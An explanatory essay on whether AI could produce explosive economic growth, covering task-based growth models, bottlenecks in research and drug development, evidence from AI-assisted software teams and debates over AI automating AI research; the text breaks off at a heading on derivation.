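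If machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but never learned the other 5%, output would rise to about 3.6 times its former level, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) of 0.3. After that, output would grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, slower than it grows now.

If machines can do everything, output depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. Suppose that each $100 of capital produces $40 of output a year, that society invests a fifth of output, and that 5% of capital wears out annually. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 40% − 5% = 3% a year. If new ideas double the productivity of capital, capital grows by 11% a year, and if they double it again, by 27%. Growth keeps accelerating, and mathematically, income becomes infinite at a definite date. A real economy would run short of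 energy or materials first, but growth could become extremely fast before then.

Jones and Tonetti's baseline lies between these cases. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The outcome depends on Φ, a number that measures how strongly each gain in output feeds back into further gains. If Φ is below one, growth settles at a rate of Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. If Φ is above one, growth explodes.

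Several other papers derive explosive growth, each under its own conditions. In April 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published a model in which advances in one field of technology speed up research in others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. Nobody has yet established whether it spreads that fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists, as future work, measuring when acceleration sustains itself once feedback through the wider economy is included.

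In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model another way the economy could become fully automated. When a firm uses machines for a task, it collects data that make the machines better at it. If tasks are complements, automation rises steadily until capital does every task. So weak links do not by themselves rule out explosive growth. Growth is permanently limited only if there is some essential task that machines never learn to do.

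### What past automation suggests

To estimate how fast this might happen, Jones and Tonetti first measure what automation did for the US economy between 1950 and 2023. They focus on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that growth in the amount of labour and capital cannot explain. They split its growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (how much faster machines improve than people).

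For private business, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the growth.

Switching itself contributes nothing, because a firm replaces a welder with a robot when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the robot's productivity grows faster than the welder's. With a gap of 3.6 percentage points a year, the robot's productivity relative to the welder's rises by about 42% in ten years. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken on another task, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth, because the tasks left to people would have held it back more and more.

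In an economy with weak links, making AI better at tasks that machines already do adds little, while extending machines to new tasks adds a lot. This is a stronger argument for building AI that can do a wider range of tasks than for building AI that is better at mathematics or programming.

The historical estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. No statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By its estimates, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The estimate of automation's contribution to past growth has also changed. In January, freezing automation in 1950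 eliminated essentially all TFP growth in the estimates. In February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributed around half of past growth to automation. The 87% figure dates from March.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti run their model forward from 2020 under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates very slowly. In their January version, output per person was 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They warned that the numbers would change, and in March the 2060 figure fell to 13%. The matching point on a chart in Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), is 15%. Whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or none makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

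In the other scenario, labelled "Moore's Law everywhere" in the slides, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. In the March version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential task. In the May slides, growth is faster still and reaches 13%.

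The feedback number explains both paths. It is 0.95 in the historical scenario, and with population growing at 1% a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 0.95 × 1%/0.05 = 19%. That is far above normal growth, but the economy takes centuries to get near it. In the fast scenario, the number is 2.06. In a simplified version of the model, the explosion then comes 1/(1.06 × 0.042) ≈ 23 years after the start, where 0.042 is the initial growth rate. In the full model, it takes about 40 years because weak links slow growth.

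That initial rate is already about twice the historical US average, so the fast scenario assumes that growth had sped up by 2020. If growth sped up later, the explosion would also come later. The slow scenario is also fragile, because its feedback number of 0.95 is just below the threshold for explosive growth. In the January version, the same scenario was above that threshold.

### Would AI break with the past?

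Critics accept much of Jones and Tonetti's history but doubt that it predicts the effects of AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) observes that a growth economist would have recognised every part of the model ten years ago, and he lists several things it leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve all machines by a common process, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to aim research at their bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

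Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, at a rate they take from past data. Coey's most damaging suggestion is that AI could reduce this difficulty by helping scientists retrieve and combine earlier work. How quickly ideas become harder to find depends on a parameter, *φ*, which Jones and Tonetti set at −2. The feedback number is proportional to 1/(1 − *φ*). If AI raised *φ* to −1 and nothing else changed, that fraction would rise from a third to a half, and the feedback number in the slow scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then explode in the slow scenario too, although not necessarily soon.

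Coey also proposes adding "digital workers" to the model. This may change less than it seems to, since the model already allows capital to replace a person completely. The important factor is how quickly AI spreads to new tasks, and firms have automated only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950.

A July 2026 review on the blog Bayesian Investor predicts that that pace will rise abruptly, with growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its main argument is that the elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and that general-purpose robots will be able to do ordinary physical work by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would not show such a change coming.

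The evidence for this is much stronger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, that length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. Progress in 2026 makes a 2% annual pace look too low for work done on a computer. But METR's tests do not cover lifting patients or rewiring old houses, two of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades. Bayesian Investor infers that the trend will extend to physical tasks, arguing that robot software now learns well and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

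The review also concedes that machines may never take over the care of people with dementia, and it does not count this care among the tasks that economic growth requires. That may be correct, but if the economy grew by 30% a year and still had too few carers, families with a relative who needs care would lack one of the benefits they most want.

### When physical work does not keep up

The model in Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Brookings Institution, 2025) has one sector that produces "intelligence", meaning everything people can do remotely, and another that produces physical work. This division differs from the usual one between office and manual jobs. Surgery and classroom teaching take a great deal of thought, but they count as physical because someone has to be there.

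AI can replace people in the intelligence sector, where its capacity grows as fast as computing does, while robots and buildings accumulate much more slowly. Since the economy needs both intelligence and physical output, each addition of intelligence is worth less than the last. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation and give the example of a school. AI might write excellent teaching materials, but a teacher still has to use them in a classroom, and at some point better materials stop helping.

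Automation has two opposing effects on wages in this model. It makes intelligence cheaper, which raises total output and the value of the physical work that complements it. It also pushes office workers into physical jobs, where more people share the same equipment and each adds less to output. In the baseline simulation, the first effect is larger initially and the second is larger later, so wages rise and then fall, and the early growth could falsely reassure workers.

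Wages follow different paths in the model under other assumptions. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and then level off. If it doubles every 24 months and intelligence can easily replace physical work, wages rise and then fall during automation, but afterwards they can grow without limit. In the model, wages cannot fall unless the share of people employed in the intelligence sector shrinks, so tracking that share provides an early test.

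The saturation argument assumes that physical inputs are fixed or grow slowly. If AI designed robots that built more robots, the physical sector would also grow quickly, and the limit would rise. Kording and Marinescu's disagreement with Bayesian Investor is therefore mainly about robots, and a more intelligent chatbot would not settle it. Taylor (2026) points out that even good robots would face limits, because AI cannot create land or natural resources.

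### What happened when programmers automated

Software development is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI took over much of the coding before it could do the rest of the job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

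Ten months later it reached the target, with the average active developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

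The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be partly because productive people chose to use AI more. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer codebases, but in those from before 2022 the rise was only 12% and could be due to chance.

Human review of the code did not keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly, leaving written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. In a separate survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

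The company kept going by automating the bottleneck too, as an optimist would predict. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. That is reassuring about obvious faults, but security holes and hard-to-maintain code may take years to cause trouble. He and his colleagues also did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

Another 2026 study came closer to measuring that. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* A model with weak links predicts roughly this gap, because a release also requires deciding what to build, testing it and coordinating the work. The number of releases can also overstate the benefit if few people use the software.

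He and colleagues tested whether better models helped. The gap between developers using AI and those working without it did not clearly widen after any of three major model releases. Few developers were still working without AI by then, so the study could easily have missed an effect. It also ended in April 2026, before the current systems were released. Still, most of the measured gain came with accumulated use, which suggests that organisations can get considerably more from a given generation of AI by learning to work with it.

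### Who receives the gains

A rise in output benefits people only if they receive some of it, and explosive growth would leave people who own no capital with the least claim on it through their work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income goes to 100% when machines can do everything, but eventually falls to zero when people keep some essential tasks, with labour getting nearly everything. Those tasks are weak links that hold back growth, but they also make workers scarce and well paid.

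Before that point, automation can raise the pay of people whose jobs it changes. Jones notes in the slides that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. They do other work besides reading scans, and that work became more valuable once they could read scans faster. Drivers whose whole job is driving don't have this protection against self-driving cars, because they have no other tasks that could become more valuable.

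Employers can also use higher productivity to cut jobs. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, starts with the payments company Block, which announced in February that AI tools would let it shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He argues that bottlenecks and falling prices could still leave workers better off overall. Lower prices help everyone who buys the product, including the workers who lost their jobs making it, but the savings do little to make up for a lost salary.

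AI may also reverse the pattern of earlier computing, which favoured educated workers. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) predict that it will favour occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often male. That could narrow the gap between office workers and tradespeople, but it would not narrow the gap between workers and owners of capital.

AI companies may keep less of the gain than their investors hope. According to research by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, summarised by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen about a thousandfold, and open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Price competition passes the gain on to the businesses that buy AI, and to their customers if those businesses compete too. Owners of things that stay scarce, such as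 land near a power station, can charge more.

Governments could redistribute the gains from AI. Jones points out that if AI transforms the economy, GDP will be high enough to leave an enormous amount to redistribute, though he expects the transition to be hard. Everyone could therefore gain, but whether they would depends on political decisions, and redistribution would be harder for countries with few AI companies or data centres to tax.

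There is little direct evidence yet on any of this. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in employment or output data. GDP may also miss some of them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites work by Coyle and Poquiz showing how national accounts can overlook better quality and saved time. Taylor adds that longer healthy lives could matter more to people than any effect on growth. However, Jones notes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its harms.

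### Would augmentation keep most of the gain?

Automation threatens wages, but an economy might lose growth if AI only helped people do cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti's production function can be used to estimate how much. Suppose AI doubled the output of cognitive work, which makes up a third of GDP, and left people in their jobs. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, GDP would rise by 14%, about three quarters of the 19% gain from infinite cognitive output. With an elasticity of 0.61, doubling would raise GDP by 22%, about a quarter of the possible 89%.

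People who think weak links severely limit growth have little economic reason to want full automation of cognitive work soon. Advocates who want it for growth need to believe that other inputs can substitute for the weak links, or that machines will soon remove them.

The comparison holds only in the short run. Automation frees people to do other work, and over decades it replaces slowly improving people with fast-improving machines. In Jones and Tonetti's history, an economy whose machines improved but never took on new tasks lost most of its growth. However, their model assumes that people and machines substitute for each other in each task, so a better computer never makes a person better at the task. Coey objects that people often work together with AI, and that improvements in AI might raise human productivity in the tasks that hold back growth. If so, the history overstates how much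 growth depends on replacing people.

Automation can also slow growth. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) draws on work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who describe a balance between technology that displaces workers and technology that creates new tasks for them. When innovation favours displacement too heavily, wages and productivity growth can suffer. The paper therefore proposes that developers test how much people achieve with AI, since tests of AI working alone encourage companies to build replacements for people.

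Firms may stop short of full automation because removing a system's last errors is expensive, and a person can often catch them for less. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how much labour additional training replaces when AI sorts items into 500 categories. For a small system, 1% more training replaced about 0.54% more labour, compared with 0.11% for a medium-sized one. With returns that low, a firm might reasonably keep a few people to check the difficult cases, unless the price of training falls quickly enough to make replacing them worthwhile.

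## How much extra intelligence speeds up research

Advocates of advanced AI expect most of the benefit of automation to come from inventions, so the benefit depends heavily on how much AI can speed up research. The usual measure is the marginal return to intelligence, which is how much sooner people reach a goal when they apply more or better intelligence and change nothing else. Amodei took the idea from economics. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot adds nothing. He argues that to predict what very intelligent AI would achieve, one has to work out what else would run short.

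### Amodei's five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that can hold up progress however clever the researchers are:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
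- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies orbiting one another, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both work.
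- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

He thinks only the last of these is absolute, and that AI can find ways around the others given time. For example, it could speed up the building of a larger accelerator, or develop a test on cells in a dish that replaces one on live animals. He therefore expects the other factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time. He acknowledges that the key question is how fast this would happen.

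Amodei is most optimistic about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives three reasons. First, the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Second, many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Third, successful projects often began with little money.

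These observations have other possible explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets the staff and equipment that make a second more likely, and a discovery that seems overdue in hindsight may have been waiting for some other technique to become cheap. The observations make it plausible that biology is short of insight, but we can't tell from them how large the shortage is.

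### A model of research with bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a calculation. He treats research as a set of tasks, such as reading papers, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. The effect of AI then depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that AI and other machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The speed of progress is proportional to

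[average of *r*^*θ* over all tasks]^(1/*θ*),

where *r* is the output of a task and *θ* (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If *θ* were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and brilliance at one task would make up for failure at another. The further *θ* falls below zero, the more the worst-performed tasks determine the result. Jones mostly uses *θ* = −1, which is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of ½ in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy.

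With *θ* = −1, a project behaves like a series of stages whose durations add up. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million on people and $1 million on machines, roughly the split in American research spending, for a three-year project. In the model, a laboratory that divides its budget well spends on each stage in proportion to the time the stage takes, so the human stages last two years and the machine stages one.

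If the machines became infinitely productive, their year of work would take no time. The laboratory could also use the $1 million it had spent on them to employ 50% more people, who would finish the remaining two years of work in 16 months. The project would then take 16 months instead of 36, which is 2.25 times as fast. That is the most the laboratory could gain from better machines if people kept all their present tasks.

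Even this estimate is too high, because the $1 million also pays for microscopes, buildings and electricity, which a smarter computer does not replace. If AI did only half of the machine work, infinite intelligence would save six months and $500,000. Spending that money on the remaining stages would shorten them from 30 months to 25, making the project 1.44 times as fast.

Much of the possible gain also comes from the first increases in productivity. Making all the machines ten times as productive speeds up the project by a factor of 1.68, and making them a hundred times as productive raises this only to 2.04. Making them infinitely productive would add very little more.

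### Taking over the tasks that people do

AI can speed up research much more if it also takes over human tasks. If it took over a quarter of them and became infinitely good at everything machines do, 18 months of human work would be left. The laboratory could spend all $3 million on that work, which used to receive $1.5 million, and finish it in nine months. The project would then be four times as fast. If AI took over 90% of the human tasks, the remaining work would take about five days, making the project 225 times as fast.

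In general, if people keep a fraction *ρ* of their tasks and machines account for a share *s* of spending, the ceiling is

1/[*ρ*(1 − *s*)]².

The table applies Jones's formulas to several cases. Like his examples, it assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. The last column gives the improvement in machine productivity that would make research ten times as fast.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Ceiling on the speed-up | Improvement needed for a tenfold speed-up |
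|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 times | About 116 times |
| 80% | 56 times | About 11 times |
| 90% | 225 times | About 6 times |
| 100% | No ceiling | About 4 times |

Jones is interested in a tenfold speed-up because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20, and some researchers reserve the term "transformative AI" for systems that would have a similar effect. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about 53% of the tasks that people do now. If people keep half of the tasks, their work takes four months even if the whole budget is spent on it, and a tenfold speed-up would require finishing in 3.6 months. Better AI would not help, because this calculation already assumes that the machines' tasks take no time.

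Beyond that threshold, the productivity AI needs falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. A system that did 60% of the human tasks would need to be more than a hundred times as productive as present machines, whereas one that did all of them would need to be only about four times as productive. As in Jones and Tonetti's economy, widening the range of tasks matters more than improving AI at its present ones. But a wider range alone is not enough, because research would be only 2.25 times as fast if machines took over every task but were no better at them than today's machines are at theirs.

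Jones's model also leaves room for him and Amodei to disagree about how much of biologists' work AI would take over. Amodei's tenfold increase in discoveries is possible under Jones's assumptions if AI does more than half of that work. Amodei says it would do nearly all of it, including running experiments through robots "or simply telling humans which experiments to run". But if humans still run the experiments, those tasks still slow the rest of the research. In Jones's terms, getting round a bottleneck means replacing a human task with a machine task or removing the need for it. His formulas give the effect of doing so but cannot predict how often AI would succeed.

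### What the model leaves out

Some of Jones's simplifications make AI look more useful than it would be. He assumes that researchers are equally good at every task, so a statistician whose work AI takes over can move straight to laboratory work. He also holds wages fixed. One laboratory might be able to hire 50% more people at the going rate, but if every laboratory tried, researchers' pay would rise and each laboratory would add fewer people.

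A more serious problem is that money can speed up any task in the model, whereas Amodei's first factor concerns delays that money cannot shorten. Twice as many technicians can prepare twice as many mice, but researchers testing whether a drug extends a mouse's life still have to wait for the mice to grow old. The model may therefore understate the limits in fields that depend on slow experiments.

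The multiples also describe only the initial jump in speed. Jones thinks the evidence suggests that each advance makes the next one harder, both in economic growth and in computer chips. If so, a single leap in AI will do less for long-run progress than it does at first. A large advance in one field may also do little overall. To live much longer, a person has to avoid cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions, so curing only one of them is not enough. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because the slowest tasks limit each field and the slowest fields limit overall progress.

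A speed-up far below tenfold could still be very valuable. Jones notes that productivity growth of 1.8% a year transformed living standards after 1870. If AI raised it to 2.6%, about the 1.44-fold increase in the example above, living standards would be roughly 50 times higher after 150 years, compared with about 15 times higher at 1.8%. This assumes the faster rate lasts for the whole period, which would probably require AI to keep improving or take over more tasks.

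### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results depend heavily on *θ*. If it were −½ instead of −1, infinitely good machines would speed up research by a factor of 3.4 rather than 2.25, even if people kept all their tasks. A tenfold speed-up would become possible once AI took over about 30% of human tasks, instead of 53%.

The best direct evidence comes from a 2019 study in which Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated *θ* separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they estimated it from differences among researchers, not machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to both. He may be right, but results from teams with a weak member may not predict what happens when software does one member's job a million times faster. The median also doesn't show how fields differ, which matters most when deciding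 where AI would help.

Jones also argues from the history of research tools. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists have not come to understand the economy proportionally faster. Telescopes and microscopes greatly improve on human eyesight, yet astronomers and biologists still have plenty of slow work. In comments that Jones discusses, the economist Bronwyn Hall adds that computing transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high. New tools can create new tasks for people, such as designing experiments that nobody could have analysed before.

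These examples are good evidence that *θ* is below zero, since otherwise such enormous improvements would have made progress explode, but they cannot show whether it is −1 or −½. Because each tool did a narrow job, their history is also a poor guide to the effect of a system that could do most of the jobs in a laboratory. Jones's formula implies that such a system would have a far larger effect.

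Researchers could measure the other two quantities by dividing real projects into tasks and comparing people with AI on each. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine learning papers. The test split the work into 8,316 separately marked pieces, and the best system managed 21% of them. Current systems would probably do much better. But this percentage is an ordinary average, which can mislead when one mistake can ruin a whole project, as one faulty part can destroy a rocket. If research is similarly sensitive to mistakes, people will still have to check the work of AI that cannot reliably check its own, however much of the rest it can do.

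### Mathematics and drug development

Extra intelligence should speed up research most in fields where the work is almost entirely thinking. Jones's examples are pure mathematics and software design, where a superintelligence could seemingly multiply progress enormously. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. Results from 2026 are consistent with this. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open since the 1930s.

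Drug development requires much more than thought. To design a cancer drug, scientists must find a mutation that drives the tumour, work out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, and find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects. They must then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein shape, but Jones says this did not speed up drug design as a whole very much.

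If AI instantly did 40% of the human tasks and half of the machine work in the example of a three-year drug project, at no cost, about 14 months of human work and six months of work by physical equipment would remain. With the whole budget spent on those stages, the project would be about 3.1 times as fast. The shares are invented, but they show how a superintelligence could solve mathematical problems hundreds of times faster than people and still be a long way from speeding up drug development tenfold.

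As AI makes ideas easier to generate, research is also limited more by the capacity to test them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on discussions with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes checking the expected surge of AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. A laboratory that can test ten compounds a month gains a lot if AI picks better ones, but gains nothing from a list of a million that it cannot rank.

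### Does intelligence itself have diminishing returns?

In Jones's model, the scarcity of other things limits even infinitely capable AI. Some critics make the more radical claim that there may not be much more intelligence to gain. Noah Smith, an economics writer, discusses several of them in his newsletter Noahpinion. Chollet, one of these critics, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Unlike a tower, which can always gain another floor, a ball can only get closer to a perfect sphere. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the limit and that machines have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages by using computers and other tools.

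Nobody, however intelligent, can call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time in the long run. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the answers to many important questions depend heavily on this kind of chance, and that people already predict them about as well as anyone could. They therefore expect AI not to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

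The forecasting contests are so far consistent with their view, since the best bots had matched teams of professionals by the summer of 2026 but had not clearly beaten them. A ceiling would produce this result, but so would steady improvement that had just reached the human level, so the next few seasons will be better evidence. Even if forecasting has a ceiling, that is little reason to expect one in other activities. Chess programs are far better than human players, and AI now proves theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove.

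The investor Clifford Sosin argues that intelligence can fill the gaps between known facts but cannot supply the missing facts about a complex system. He thinks it fills the gaps superbly in mathematics, coding and administration, where they are smooth and answers are easy to check. This is close to Amodei's point about data, but Amodei argues that AI could design and run experiments to produce new facts as well as analyse existing ones.

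Smith accepts that individual intelligence may be near its limit and gives three reasons why AI could still raise productivity enormously:

- People can copy it, and can build more robots for physical work, while falling birth rates limit the number of human minds.
- It could spread knowledge that nobody has written down. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that on one the size of Germany, the largest bump would be a millimetre high. No single employee knows how, because the skill consists of countless small tricks known to different people. AI that watched a factory through sensors might learn such tricks and suggest improvements.
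- It could find patterns too complicated for anyone to understand. Linguists never reduced conversation to simple rules, yet language models can converse. Smith suspects that other subjects, perhaps economics or the behaviour of plasmas, follow similar "cloud laws".

Copying AI researchers does not remove Jones's limits, because in his model a million cheap researchers are equivalent to one kind of machine becoming far more productive, and the tasks they cannot do still hold them up. Smith's argument therefore depends on the robots. His second and third reasons are more speculative, and both rely on AI's capacity to handle huge amounts of data quickly, not on its being cleverer than a person. If he is right, some of the largest gains could come from using systems of roughly today's intelligence in more places.

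### Feedback and harder problems

Mukunda argues that intelligence is only as powerful as the feedback it gets. Mathematics, coding and weather forecasting give quick, clear feedback, so AI has transformed them. In living bodies, it can take years to find out whether a cancer treatment works. He says people apply intelligence first where feedback is best, so the remaining problems are those where it helps less. He is therefore sceptical of Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

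One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicists at Los Alamos accounted for 4% of its cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Under Jones's formula with *θ* = −1, making the physicists infinitely productive would speed up the project by less than 9%. This is a rough guide at best, because physicists also worked out how the plants could separate uranium and make plutonium, so the cost of Los Alamos leaves out much of the thinking. A cleverer method of enrichment might also have made the plants much cheaper.

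His comparison of early aviators also supports both sides of the argument. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which shows the value of both running experiments and choosing good ones. As bicycle makers, they realised that a pilot could keep an unstable machine upright with constant small corrections, so they needed fewer resources.

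Mukunda also cites evidence that research gets harder as knowledge grows. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. This counts against an explosion of discoveries, because a given increase in intelligence produces less progress than it once did. But it is also a reason to want AI researchers, because human researchers face the same difficulty. If each further advance needs many more of them and the number of people stops growing, progress will slow unless something else supplies the extra effort.

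### What has happened in AI research

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components while people remained involved. Yet AI research ought to be one of the easier fields to speed up, because most of the work happens on computers and the companies that do it have first use of the best models.

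Figures from the same report suggest how both could be true. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running and wait for the chips to finish them. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 ordinary software firms that also found a gap between code written and software released.

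*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. That part must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a very large training run, but changing the pace of progress would take many such improvements across the whole process.

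Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's recent gains and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal points out that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's summary, not a quotation, and that the interview included no figure for the effect.

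Both statements may be accurate. The October report covered work finished by then, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking after several more releases. AI could also have contributed a great deal to particular models without making the whole process much faster, especially if it did work that a growing staff would otherwise have done. Four launches in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release several variants of the same advance. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to emphasise progress, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, was planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The October assessment is more careful, but it may already be out of date.

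Acceleration is difficult to measure even with full access to a laboratory. Capability indexes, which combine a model's scores on many tests, have no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares one of them to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A straight line on such an index could therefore hide an acceleration, and a bend could be an artefact of the tests. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that test scores may also not reflect how much AI automates in practice. They propose that companies track automation directly, and also track whether it speeds up progress in AI capabilities more than work on safety.

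Staff of the main Western AI companies also wrote, in a 2026 statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research but that the size of the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, cited by Mukunda, used a model to estimate a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit three years of progress into one. That estimate is consistent with Google's finding, because a company whose staff still have to guide most code changes is far from full automation. In Jones's model, too, the large gains arrive only after machines have taken over most of what people do, so a small effect today is poor evidence that the effect will stay small.

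## Generating new evidence by derivation, simulation and experiment

A biologist who wants to know whether a protein causes a disease may find that nobody has measured it in the right kind of cell, and no AI, however intelligent, can analyse missing data. Many biologists doubt ambitious claims about AI for this reason. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei quotes their usual objection that AI "can't produce more data or improve the quality of the data".

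The objection holds for a fixed set of measurements, but researchers also produce new evidence. They derive conclusions from what they already know, simulate things they have not measured, and run experiments. AI can help with all three, but derivation is the only one it can do entirely by itself.

### Derivation

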